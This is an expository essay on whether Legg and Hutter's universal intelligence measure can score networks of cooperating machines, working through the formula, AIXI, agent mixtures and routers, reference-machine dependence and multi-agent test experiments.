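# Does Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence apply to networks of cooperating machines?

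## What the definition says and what counts as a network

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well a machine does across tasks in general. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two researchers in the theory of machine learning, proposed it in the mid-2000s, along with a one-sentence definition of intelligence. Researchers still quote that definition to explain what they mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the broad competence of a human being. Both the definition and the formula refer to "an agent", in the singular, but many AI systems are networks of machines or programs that exchange information and work on common tasks. Whether a network can have a universal intelligence score, and whether it could count as generally intelligent without one, depends a good deal on what the formula requires of an agent, which is less than the word suggests.

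### Where the definition comes from

Legg and Hutter based their definition of intelligence on other people's. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, Legg and Hutter (2005) observed that experts on human intelligence had reached no consensus but that most of their views shared a few features, which they summarized as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) listed some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and identified the features that recurred. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. The version that lasted omits the word "general" and says that intelligence measures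 how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter's definition judges intelligence by results. It does not mention reasoning, planning or learning because, as Legg and Hutter argued in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an agent that lacked any of these would do worse in some environments and so would count as less intelligent anyway. It does refer to an "individual". The psychologists on the list were mostly defining intelligence for individual people, and sometimes for individual animals. Legg and Hutter kept the individual because it was the most elementary thing these definitions had in common, but they did not argue that only individuals could qualify.

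Paraphrases of the definition can shift its meaning. In *AGI safety from first principles*, a long essay on the risks of advanced AI, Richard Ngo paraphrased it as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. A reader objected in 2021 that this meant something different, giving the example of a child who does pattern puzzles without much interest. Ngo replied that he had meant only a slight rephrasing. The reader had a point, because Legg and Hutter's formula counts the reward an agent actually collects, and a bored child collects little. A group would also collect little if its members could solve a problem together but never cooperated on it.

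### The formula, step by step

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, and the agent returns an action $a$, producing a history $o_1r_1a_1o_2r_2a_2o_3r_3\dots$ The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. Legg and Hutter borrowed this arrangement from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, because a tester can reward a dog or an arbitrary machine without having to explain the task in words, which neither would understand. The goal is therefore part of the environment. A chess environment rewards a win and a maze environment rewards reaching the exit, so a tester sets a new task by changing the environment, not the agent.

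The definition represents the agent only as a policy, written $\pi$. A policy is the rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible next actions, from everything the agent has seen and done so far. For example, $\pi(a_2 \mid o_1r_1a_1o_2r_2)$ is the probability of a particular second action, given everything up to and including the second reward. The environment, written $\mu$, similarly gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the history up to that point. How the agent arrives at its actions makes no difference. Legg and Hutter allow for an algorithm, a function that no computer could calculate, and a human pressing buttons on a keyboard. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) require only that an agent can generate output and receive input that includes a reward.

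Legg and Hutter give the example of a coin game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the rounds. Guessing 0, 1 or 2 at random is right in a third of them. With a cleverer policy, the player counts the heads and changes the guess if the coins look biased.

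To compare policies one needs a total, and an endless game can pay out an infinite one. The usual remedy is to shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per round. With a factor of 0.95, however, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and Legg and Hutter objected that for any such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. They put the limit on the environments instead and admitted only those whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The value of a policy in an environment is then simply its expected total reward:

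$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The coin game would meet this condition if a correct guess earned a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, the policy of always guessing one head would have a value of 0.5, and guessing at random would have a value of about 0.33.

Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" includes every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, subject to the cap on rewards. This was the widest range they considered reasonable. It contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all be given equal weight in an average. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A sensible person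 asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although there is a polynomial that fits all four numbers and continues with 58. Agents that reason in this way will, on average, score higher on a measure that favours simple environments.

The definition measures the simplicity of an environment by its Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low $K$, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has a high $K$, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each additional bit halves it. A very complex environment gets a tiny weight even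 if it is easy, for example because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

All that remains is to multiply and add. The universal intelligence of a policy is its value in each environment, times the weight of that environment, summed over the whole set $E$ of permitted environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Legg and Hutter deliberately left the computing resources an agent uses out of this sum. They remark that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. So a system that fills ten thousand machines does not score lower for its size, and any comparison between a network and a single machine with equal resources has to account for those resources separately.

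Three environments are enough to see how the weights work. The figures below are an illustration and describe no real system.

| | Value where $K=1$ (weight 0.5) | Value where $K=2$ (weight 0.25) | Value where $K=3$ (weight 0.125) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.475 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.400 |

Agent A scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.475, and agent B scores 0.400 by the same formula. B does well in two of the three environments and has the higher unweighted average, 0.6 against 0.4. A's weighted score is higher because A does well in the simplest environment, which carries more than half of the total weight.

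That ranking is fragile because $K$ is the length of a program in a particular language, and another language may give a different environment the shortest program. If the environments with $K=1$ and $K=2$ swap values, A's score drops to 0.325 and B's rises to 0.550. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can reorder agents in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to remove it. Using only three environments exaggerates the problem. Still, because A and B have complementary strengths, they are obvious candidates for a small network that mixes their policies or sends each environment to the better of the two, and how much that network gains will depend on the same weights.

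### The best possible agent, and attempts at a test

The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined some years before the measure existed. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, each with a weight of $2^{-K}$. It revises the weights as observations come in, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward across the hypotheses not yet ruled out. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that places AIXI first by construction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, explains that AIXI does not earn the most in every environment, and a specialist may well beat it in the environment it specializes in, but no policy can earn more than AIXI on the weighted average.

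Nobody can run AIXI or calculate the exact score of any other agent, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter regarded this as a drawback of the measure as a test, not as a flaw in the definition. They pointed out that mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although no finite set of checks can establish that a given sequence has none. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, anyone could build a regular sequence that passes. The defence seems fair, but every claim about the universal intelligence of an actual machine or network is still an estimate or an argument rather than an exact measurement.

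Legg and Veness (2011) made an early attempt at such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They produced environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for random events. Short programs turn up more often in a random draw than long ones, so the sampling itself supplied the weights in the sum. They discarded the programs that ran for too long, let each agent interact with thousands of the others for a fixed number of rounds, and averaged the rewards into a score they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Purely random behaviour scores zero.

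Over 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order. Random behaviour scored lowest, followed by a program that only tracks which action has worked best so far, three increasingly refined versions of a standard learning method, and finally a scaled-down approximation of AIXI. The AIXI approximation no longer ranked first in shorter trials, apparently because its richer model of the world takes longer to learn. The ranking held under small changes to the reference machine, such as a larger set of symbols, but Legg and Veness tried only one basic design for the machine and described it as a single data point. Every agent they tested was a single program, so the results provide no direct evidence about networks.

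Genewein and colleagues report that more recent approximations of AIXI remain impractical. They also point out that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it cannot consider the possibility that its environment contains another AIXI. A 2025 extension, they report, does allow for several ideal agents. The limitation in the original theory concerns AIXI's own reasoning, so one can still apply the score to a group, but it suggests that the theory was not designed with groups in mind.

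### AGI and superintelligence on the same scale

Nobody can calculate the score, so it has mainly been used as a conceptual scale. Genewein and colleagues place AGI, artificial superintelligence (ASI) and AIXI along it. They define AGI as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI is much further up, with superhuman ability in virtually all domains that people care about, so a program that excels only at Go or at predicting protein shapes doesn't qualify. AIXI is at the top of the scale, a level that real systems could approach but never reach. Genewein and colleagues draw no sharp thresholds between these levels and consider them unnecessary, because intelligence on this measure is a continuum and ASI only needs to be well above AGI.

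They also say that they do not mean the score literally, and it is hard to see how they could, since nobody has located a human being on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspected in 2007 that humans might not score especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. In practice, the "human level" in the definition of AGI comes from comparing systems with people on tasks that people do. The formula adds the idea that these tasks are a sample from a much broader range, and that systems can have the same general ability to different degrees.

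Genewein and colleagues ask that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperform large groups of human experts. As an example, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The ASI should also need perhaps a tenth of the time. They add that one ASI may itself be a collective of millions of instances acting in parallel. They say they set the standard this high partly to avoid distinguishing precisely between individuals and collectives.

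That is reasonable for a paper about how AI might develop after AGI, but it leaves a problem unsolved. If a million cooperating instances count as one system when together they are superhuman, then presumably a hundred can count as one system when together they are only as capable as a person. A group of AIs could then be an AGI even though none of its members is one, so someone has to specify which groups qualify.

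### Three kinds of network

The question is difficult partly because the word "network" covers systems with little in common. Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* (2020) distinguishes three possibilities, each of which raises a different problem for the definition.

One kind of network is a single AGI made up of several modules that its developers train together, end to end, on a single measure of success. Legg and Hutter's formula should fairly clearly apply to the whole system, because the whole receives the observations and rewards and returns the actions, and no module does so on its own. The remaining question is whether the internal arrangement can ever matter, for instance when the modules run on machines far apart, or when a router, a component that decides which module handles a task, stands in front of them.

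The network could also be a system of linked AI services, as the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed. Each service handles a limited kind of task, and together they are supposed to cover any task. Each would score badly on its own. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly but could do nothing else, has very low universal intelligence. Grouping specialized services does not obviously raise the score. In their survey of tests, Legg and Hutter warn that a collection of special-purpose algorithms might earn a respectable IQ score and still be nearly useless on problems outside the test.

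That warning applies to a fixed bundle, though, and Drexler has in mind a system that can produce new services as new tasks arise. It is harder to say whether AI services form an agent that can be scored. Different customers send in different tasks, the results go back to different places, and it is not clear that any one stream of rewards belongs to the whole system.

Ngo uses the term "collective AGI" for many AIs, each generally intelligent by itself, that work together somewhat as people do. He thought that one would arise one way or another. Even if developers trained only one AGI, they would have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. The members of such a collective differ from modules and AI services. They cooperate because it suits each of them, not because a central training process fitted them to one another. They are much alike, and may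 even start out identical. Each can take on various roles and might have large-scale goals of its own.

Ngo treats the whole collective as one AGI by analogy with humans. He writes that, from the point of view of chimpanzees, the trouble was that millions of humans became far more intelligent as a group through cultural evolution, not that any individual human was clever enough to take over the world. Each member of a collective AGI is an agent with its own score. The open questions are whether the group also has a score, whether anyone could work it out from the members' scores, and whose goals it would measure.

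These kinds are not sharply separated. A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that the line between one AI and many is a real division in nature, and suggested two ways to make it clearer. The first is to ask whether the parts have different final goals, so that each has to treat the others as players in a game. The second is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers and ask whether both sides would still be pursuing something afterwards. Presumably the members of a collective AGI would be, but tightly coupled modules would not. AI services could go either way, depending on how much each relies on the rest.

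People have given three answers to whether the definition applies to such networks. The first is that it applies as it stands, because any network that takes in observations and rewards and returns actions has a policy, and the definition gives every policy a score. The second is that it applies once someone tests the group as a whole, because the members' separate abilities do not determine what they achieve together. The third, Drexler's, is that a network could be capable of any task without being an agent, so general intelligence in the practical sense could be achieved without a system that fits the definition.

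## The view that the definition applies as it stands

The simplest answer is that the definition needs no change. The formula treats an agent only as a policy. Suppose a thousand machines share one input and one output. They receive an observation and a reward through the input, exchange messages freely, and eventually send a single action through the output. Given the history, each possible action has some probability of being sent. Those probabilities, over all histories, are the network's policy, and the formula assigns a score to every policy.

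Legg and Hutter argue that their definition applies to any system that can receive and generate information in order to achieve goals, because it "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". They don't discuss networks at this point, but it is hard to see why a network with a shared input and output would not qualify.

Anyone who wants to exclude networks also has to explain why the same rule would not exclude most of the machines that people already test. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter treat as a single, very narrow agent, was a parallel computer with hundreds of special-purpose chess chips. Many current language models are mixtures of experts, in which a built-in router passes each fragment of text to a few of the model's many sub-networks, or "experts". Testers give the whole model one score. Human intelligence tests also measure a collective if, as Marvin Minsky argued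 in *The Society of Mind* (1986), the mind works through many small processes that have no intelligence individually.

These examples show that having parts does not disqualify a system. They are weaker evidence about loose networks, because the parts of Deep Blue or of a mixture-of-experts model have no function outside the whole system.

Some people reject the premise that only outward behaviour counts. R. R. Gudwin, one of the researchers whose definitions Legg and Hutter collected, agrees that intelligence involves succeeding in many environments but thinks that a tester must also examine the system's architecture. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that a machine could pass a conversation test without any real intelligence, for example by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that such a table might be impossibly large in practice. They grant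 that it is logically possible, but note that the same objection applies to most intelligence tests. Their position is "to not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside". The objection also applies to single machines, such as one that uses the lookup table, so it gives no special reason to exclude networks.

More awkwardly, the argument works for too many groupings. Given ten cooperating machines, a tester can treat all ten as the agent, or treat one as the agent and the other nine as part of its environment, since the permitted environments include all computable cooperative tasks. Both descriptions yield a legitimate score, and the formula doesn't specify which to use. Who should draw the boundary between agent and environment is a separate problem.

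### Collectives in *From AGI to ASI*

Legg and Hutter's later work suggests that they accept the consequence. *From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues first posted in June 2026 and have since revised, puts collectives on the same informal scale as individual systems, without adjustment. It does the same with the human experts whom a superintelligence has to outperform. A footnote sets the standard as the best a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size.

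The paper describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, models and data; new kinds of algorithm; the formation of group agents; and AI that improves AI. A group agent is an organised group that one can treat as having its own beliefs and aims. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a fully automated corporation. They consider both centrally directed groups, which might consist of copies of one AI, and markets in which AIs coordinate through prices and auctions. A centrally directed group fits the formula easily if its decisions leave through one channel. A market is harder to fit because it has no obvious shared output.

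Genewein and colleagues also argue that groups might matter a great deal. If individual AIs stop improving at about human level while computing power keeps growing, developers could run millions of instances, which could divide up large problems as human organisations do. The authors find it hard to deny that millions or billions of much faster human-level instances would amount to superintelligence, even though no single instance would be a genius. They leave open whether this would work for most tasks or only for a fairly narrow set, and whether extra computing power is better used to run more instances or one larger model.

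So two of the people who proposed the definition are willing to apply it to groups. This is useful evidence of what they mean by it, but it doesn't show that any group would score well. The paper also warns that two agents with similar scores below the maximum may be good at almost entirely different things. The same would be true of a network and a single system with similar scores.

### A network that picks one member by lot

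For one simple kind of network, the members' scores determine the group's score exactly. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that choose a member by lottery, an idea taken from the Athenian practice of filling public offices by lot. The group draws member $i$ with probability $w_i$ at the start of an interaction, and that member takes every action until the end.

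A programmer could build this in a few lines. It is less obvious that it counts as an agent in the formal sense, because a policy is just a mathematical function of the history. It has no moment at which it starts up, no random number generator and no private memory in which to record the result of the draw. Alexander and colleagues nevertheless found a policy that behaves exactly like the lottery:

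$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, P_i(ha)}{\sum_i w_i\, P_i(h)}$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $ha$ is that history followed by the action $a$. $P_i(h)$ is the probability that member $i$ would have taken all the actions in $h$, given the observations and rewards that $h$ contains. (If the denominator is zero, the history can never occur, and the definition simply makes all actions equally likely.)

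One way to understand the fraction is to imagine a spectator who knows the members but did not see the draw. Suppose there are two members with equal weights. The first always goes left, and the second tosses a fair coin between left and right. The spectator expects the first move to be left with probability 0.75. If it is, the first member is now more likely to have been drawn, and the probability that the next move is left rises to about 0.83. If the first move is right, the spectator can rule out the first member, and the probability that the next move is left falls to 0.5. The mixture policy chooses its moves with exactly these probabilities.

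The theorem follows from some cancelling. The probability of a whole sequence of actions is the product of one such fraction per action, and each denominator cancels the numerator before it. What remains is $\sum_i w_i P_i(h)$, the weighted average of the members' own probabilities. The environment multiplies this by a factor that is the same for every member. Expected reward is a sum over histories, each history's reward times its probability, so it averages in the same way, and so does the score:

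$$\Upsilon(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \sum_i w_i\, \Upsilon(\pi_i)$$

In the example with three environments, agent A scored 0.475 and agent B scored 0.400, so a network that tosses a fair coin to choose between them scores 0.4375. Alexander and colleagues present this as reassuring, because combining two agents this way cannot compound their weaknesses. By the same reasoning, a network that picks among agents at random cannot combine their strengths to score higher than the best of them.

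The construction supports the input-output argument because it turns a random draw, and the memory of that draw, into an ordinary policy. The same paper also gives the counterexample of an agent that checks the computer's clock and acts as one member in the morning and another in the afternoon. Such an agent is easy to build, but no policy corresponds to it, because the time of day is not in the history of observations and rewards. Members of real networks often have private inputs like this, such as their own internet connections or users. To score such a network, a tester must first turn those inputs into observations.

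The theorem also depends on drawing a member only once. Legg and Hutter describe a tiny environment with two actions, up and down, that pays a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. Two members, one that always plays up and one that always plays down, each earn nothing there alone. A lottery between them also earns nothing, but if they take turns, they collect every reward. In an environment that rewards repeating the previous action, the same two members would each do perfectly alone and earn nothing by taking turns. The members are the same throughout, so the difference in reward within each environment comes from how they are organised.

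### A network that picks the right member

Most designers would prefer a router to a lottery. In the three-environment example, A does better where $K=1$ and B does better in the other two, and the better member's value is always 0.8. A perfect router would therefore achieve a value of 0.8 in every environment, giving it a score of 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.700, far above either member's score.

Real routers make mistakes. If a router picks the better member with probability $q$ in every environment, its value in each is $0.8q + 0.2(1-q)$, and its score is

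$$0.875 \times (0.2 + 0.6q).$$

A router that is right 75% of the time scores 0.569. One that is right half the time scores 0.4375, the same as the coin toss. If the router is right less than about 57% of the time, the network would score higher with B switched off.

The network's score also depends on where the router makes its mistakes. Suppose the router is always right in the two more complex environments but only 25% right in the simplest one. Averaged over the three environments, it is still right 75% of the time, but the network's score drops to 0.475, exactly what A achieves alone. If the mistakes fall in the most complex environment instead, the score is 0.644. A router's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the network's score unless one also knows how much weight the misrouted tasks carry.

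A perfect router may not be possible, because the router has to work out from the observations and rewards which environment it is facing. If two environments begin identically but suit different members, no policy can assign both to the right member from the start. The network could begin with one member and switch later, but it would lose any rewards it missed in the meantime. Those could be most of the rewards available, since the total in each environment is capped and most of it may come in the first few rounds.

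With the same two members, the network can score anywhere from 0.175, if the router is always wrong, to 0.700. This is consistent with the view that the definition applies as it stands, because the router is part of the network, its skill is part of the network's policy, and the formula scores that policy. But someone who knew only the scores of A and B could not predict the network's score.

### Whether better members make a better team

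*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) examines whether improving every member of a team improves the team. It considers a team with a very crude router, which has one member act throughout if the first observation is an even number and the other if it is odd.

Alexander proved that the hope is justified for his own way of comparing agents. He treats environments as voters. Each votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin, and an ultrafilter, a device from mathematical logic, determines which sets of environments count as a winning bloc. He showed that if both members of one team beat their counterparts in the other, the first team beats the second. He proved a similar result for more flexible teams, which wait until their members disagree about what to do before following one of them, but it needs the stronger assumption that each member of the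 first team beats both members of the second.

Alexander then asked whether the same results hold for universal intelligence, and left the question open. The answer for the crude router is probably no, because universal intelligence counts the size of rewards. He describes in words how counting reward size makes the result fail, and this report illustrates the problem with invented figures. The example has two equally weighted environments, one that opens with an even number and one with an odd number. The first member handles the even one and the second handles the odd one.

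| | Value, even | Value, odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old first member | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| New first member | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Old second member | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| New second member | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Old team | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| New team | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Each replacement scores twice as high on average as the member it replaces, but the team gets worse because the router keeps sending each new member the one kind of work it does slightly worse than the old one. The same should be possible under the full formula, since an agent can follow different rules depending on whether its first observation is even or odd. Upgrading the models in a network without changing the router carries this risk.

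Alexander's voting method also implies that a team of either of these kinds always ranks exactly level with one of its members. Such a team can never beat both, whereas the perfect router in the example beats both easily. Whether a network counts as more intelligent than its members can therefore depend on how one adds up performance across environments. Alexander thought the conflict with universal intelligence was smaller than it first appeared. One could contrive a reference machine that needs very long programs to describe environments with odd first observations. Those environments would then carry almost no weight, so the team would score about the same as the member that handles the even ones.

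### The reference machine

That contrived machine is an extreme case of a general problem, which is that the weights depend on the reference machine. Jan Leike and Hutter discussed this problem in 2015 in *Bad universal priors and notions of optimality*. Alexander cites them when he lists this dependence as one of two problems with the measure. Alexander and colleagues, including Hutter, call the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

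A network's place in the ranking depends on the choice of reference machine just as much as the places of A and B do. Another reference machine could reverse the three weights, giving 0.125 to the environment where A excels and 0.5 to the last one.

| | Score, original weights | Score, reversed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.475 | 0.250 |
| Agent B | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| Equal mixture | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
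| Router right 75% of the time | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| Perfect router | 0.700 | 0.700 |

With the original weights, the 75% router beats both of its members. With the reversed weights it loses to B, and it would have to be right about 86% of the time to catch up. Nothing about the machines has changed. (The last three rows stay the same only because those networks happen to have equal values in all three environments.)

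The usual defence is that reference machines can simulate one another. If a program of $c$ bits lets the new machine simulate the old one, then no environment's complexity $K$ can rise by more than $c$ bits, and Legg and Hutter expect $c$ to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the score, so a simulator of only ten bits could cut that weight to about a thousandth of what it was. In the example, a shift of just two bits reverses the weights. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often regard the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but accept that it may matter in practice.

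Some comparisons give the same result on every reference machine. The perfect router matches or beats both members in every environment, and every environment has some positive weight, so it must score higher than either member on any reference machine. The same holds for any network that is never worse than a rival and sometimes better. But most real networks will probably do better than a rival on some tasks and worse on others, if only because their members have to spend effort communicating. Their ranking then depends on the weights the reference machine gives to those tasks.

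Alexander also complains that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. He notes that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. This seems bad for networks, because people often build them for jobs that are too big and complicated for one machine, and doing those jobs better would barely raise the score. But the complaint is only partly convincing, because an environment with a short description can still be very hard to do well in. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, and a large network might play it much better than any of its members.

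### Agreeing on the tasks

An obvious reply is to stop averaging over every computable environment and agree on the tasks that matter. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the full set too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". Fixing the list of tasks and their weights would settle the dispute between B and the 75% router, because everyone could look up which of the two columns applies. A tester could also measure a network by running the listed tasks, without having to calculate $K$.

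Restricting the measure to a list of tasks means it is no longer universal. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that strictly excluding other environments would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. AIXI is certain to beat more specialised algorithms only once the range of tasks is broad enough. The scale would lose its fixed upper end, and a high score would mean only that a system is good at the tasks on the list.

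A milder option is to keep every environment but give more weight to the ones people care about. Genewein and colleagues describe changing the reference machine as a way of doing this. The original problem also lies in the choice of reference machine, so the proposed solution differs only in that someone makes that choice deliberately.

It is also the kind of choice that Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid. They objected that the result of an ordinary intelligence test depends on which problems the designer includes and how much each one counts, and that both reflect the designer's culture and theories. They meant to remove the designer's preferences by basing the weights on computation. But Alexander and colleagues proved that, under some weak technical conditions, any measure that averages performance across environments is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to performance in one particular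 environment. Choosing the weights is therefore the same as choosing a single, very elaborate test, which makes the measure look less different from an ordinary test than Legg and Hutter wanted.

The choice of tasks can easily decide whether a network ranks above a single system. A large group of machines will do better on jobs that split into independent pieces, while one capable machine will do better on long problems in which each step depends on the last. Two teams of researchers could both apply the definition correctly and still reach opposite rankings because they disagree about which tasks are worth doing.

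## The view that groups must be tested in their own right

Even with an agreed list of tasks, knowing the members of a network is not enough to predict how well it will do, as the example of agents A and B and their router showed. Some researchers therefore hold that a group can be a test subject like any other, but that the group itself must be tested.

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe set out to turn Legg and Hutter's score into a test that people could administer. They remark in a footnote that testers usually evaluate intelligent systems as individuals but could also evaluate a "group, society, colony or swarm", especially where very simple individuals achieve a higher intelligence by collaborating. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence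 testing environments* (2012), describe the test as suitable for any kind of agent, "including hybrids and communities". The 2010 paper contains no experiments on groups, which came later, mostly from the two men's students and collaborators.

### From a formula to a test

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's sum exactly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued that approximating it in the obvious way, by drawing a random sample of environments, stopping each one after a fixed number of rounds and estimating $K$, would not produce a good test.

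One difficulty is that simple environments carry almost all the weight, which Alexander later complained about too. They estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of four bits or less would carry about 95% of it. An agent that solved every environment up to 20 bits and none beyond would easily outscore one that did reasonably well throughout, and they doubted that the first agent would really be more intelligent.

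Many simple environments also fail to distinguish between agents, for example because they give the same reward forever. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore allow only environments in which the agent can always affect its rewards within a set number of rounds. The agent can still make irreversible mistakes, such as going through the wrong door and never getting back, as long as its choices behind the door still affect its rewards.

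They also changed the rewards, which in the new test lie between −1 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. The tester averages them over the rounds. Each environment must be balanced, which means that random behaviour earns zero on average. Otherwise a program could collect reward without any skill by acting very fast and at random. This precaution matters more for groups, because a hundred random agents would collect a hundred times as much positive reward as one.

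Their substitute for $K$ adds the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond. A computer can calculate this sum for a limited number of rounds. Slow environments also count as complex, so an agent seldom has to wait during the test.

That leaves the question of how hard and how long the test should be, which depends on an agent the tester knows nothing about. The test adapts as it goes along, rather like a video game. It begins with the simplest environments and a time slot of, say, a microsecond. After each environment, it adjusts the complexity level $\xi$ according to the average reward $r$ that the agent has just earned, and lengthens the time slot $\tau$ by half:

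$$\xi \leftarrow \xi\left(1+\frac{r}{2}\right), \qquad \tau \leftarrow 1.5\,\tau$$

An agent that earns 0.5 at level 8 moves up to level 10, and one that earns −0.5 drops to level 6. No agent meets the same environment twice. The time slot starts at a microsecond, so a person who needs a second to react can't do anything at first, but after 34 increases the slot is almost a second long. The tester can stop at any point, and the score is the average reward over the environments used so far.

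Unlike Legg and Hutter's definition, this test takes speed into account, which could considerably affect a network's score. If the members spend a minute exchanging messages before each action, the network earns nothing until the slots are longer than a minute. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also provide a version that counts rounds instead of seconds, and they suggest giving an unknown agent both versions. A network that did well only when rounds were counted would be capable but slow.

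Most of the experiments on groups use environments that are variations on a chase. Two objects named Good and Evil move around a set of connected cells, and the agent tries to stay near Good and away from Evil. In the simplest version, on a grid of 9 by 9 cells, the reward in each round depends on the agent's distances $d_G$ and $d_E$ from the two objects:

$$r = \frac{1}{d_G+1} - \frac{1}{d_E+1}$$

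An agent that shares a cell with Good and is five cells away from Evil earns 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Good and Evil follow equivalent rules, so an agent that wanders at random earns nothing on average. Hernández-Orallo generalised this into the Lambda (Λ) class of environments, in which the cells can be connected in any pattern, Good and Evil can follow any computable rule, and other agents can join.

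The experiments used much simpler versions, in which Good and Evil mostly repeat a fixed sequence of moves. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues report that people and basic learning programs scored similarly on one of these versions. A test of general intelligence should distinguish a person from a program that learns from a table. The group experiments are therefore better evidence about how cooperation works on one kind of task than about general ability.

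### Learning programs in company

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the early test might have missed the difference because it contained hardly any other agents. They built worlds of nine cells in which Good and Evil leave rewards behind. Each reward halves every round until an agent enters the cell and takes it.

The experiments used six agents. An oracle was told in advance where Good would go next, a follower moved to Good whenever it was in a neighbouring cell, and a third agent moved at random. The other three were standard learning programs, Q-learning and its variants SARSA and QV-learning. Each learner keeps a table of the situations it can observe and gradually learns which action brings the most reward in each. When each agent was alone in a world, the follower averaged slightly more than 0.5, and the learners came close to that after 10,000 rounds.

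The experimenters then put all six agents into the same world, where agents in the same cell divided its reward equally. The learners did no better than the random agent. They still averaged less than 0.02 without the oracle and the follower, so the oracle's share of the rewards does not fully explain their poor results. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute these results to the size of the learners' tables. Each extra agent can be in any of nine cells, so five companions can multiply the number of situations by up to $9^5$, or 59,049. When the random agent was also removed and the learners had 100,000 rounds to learn, Q-learning and SARSA approached 0.2 and QV-learning reached about 0.1.

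In the cooperative version, every agent received the average of what all the agents had collected, but the learners in the group of six did as badly as before. Three learners and a random agent did worse when they pooled their rewards than when they competed. If one of four agents makes a move that earns 1, it receives only 0.25 of that, mixed with the results of the other three agents' moves, so it can hardly tell which of its own actions were worth repeating. Without the random agent, pooling eventually worked slightly better than competition, and SARSA benefited most.

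In a final experiment, a team of two Q-learning agents competed against a team of two SARSA agents. Neither team clearly won, but in each team one member usually earned about 0.13 and the other almost nothing. A tester who recorded only each team's pooled reward would have missed this difference between teammates.

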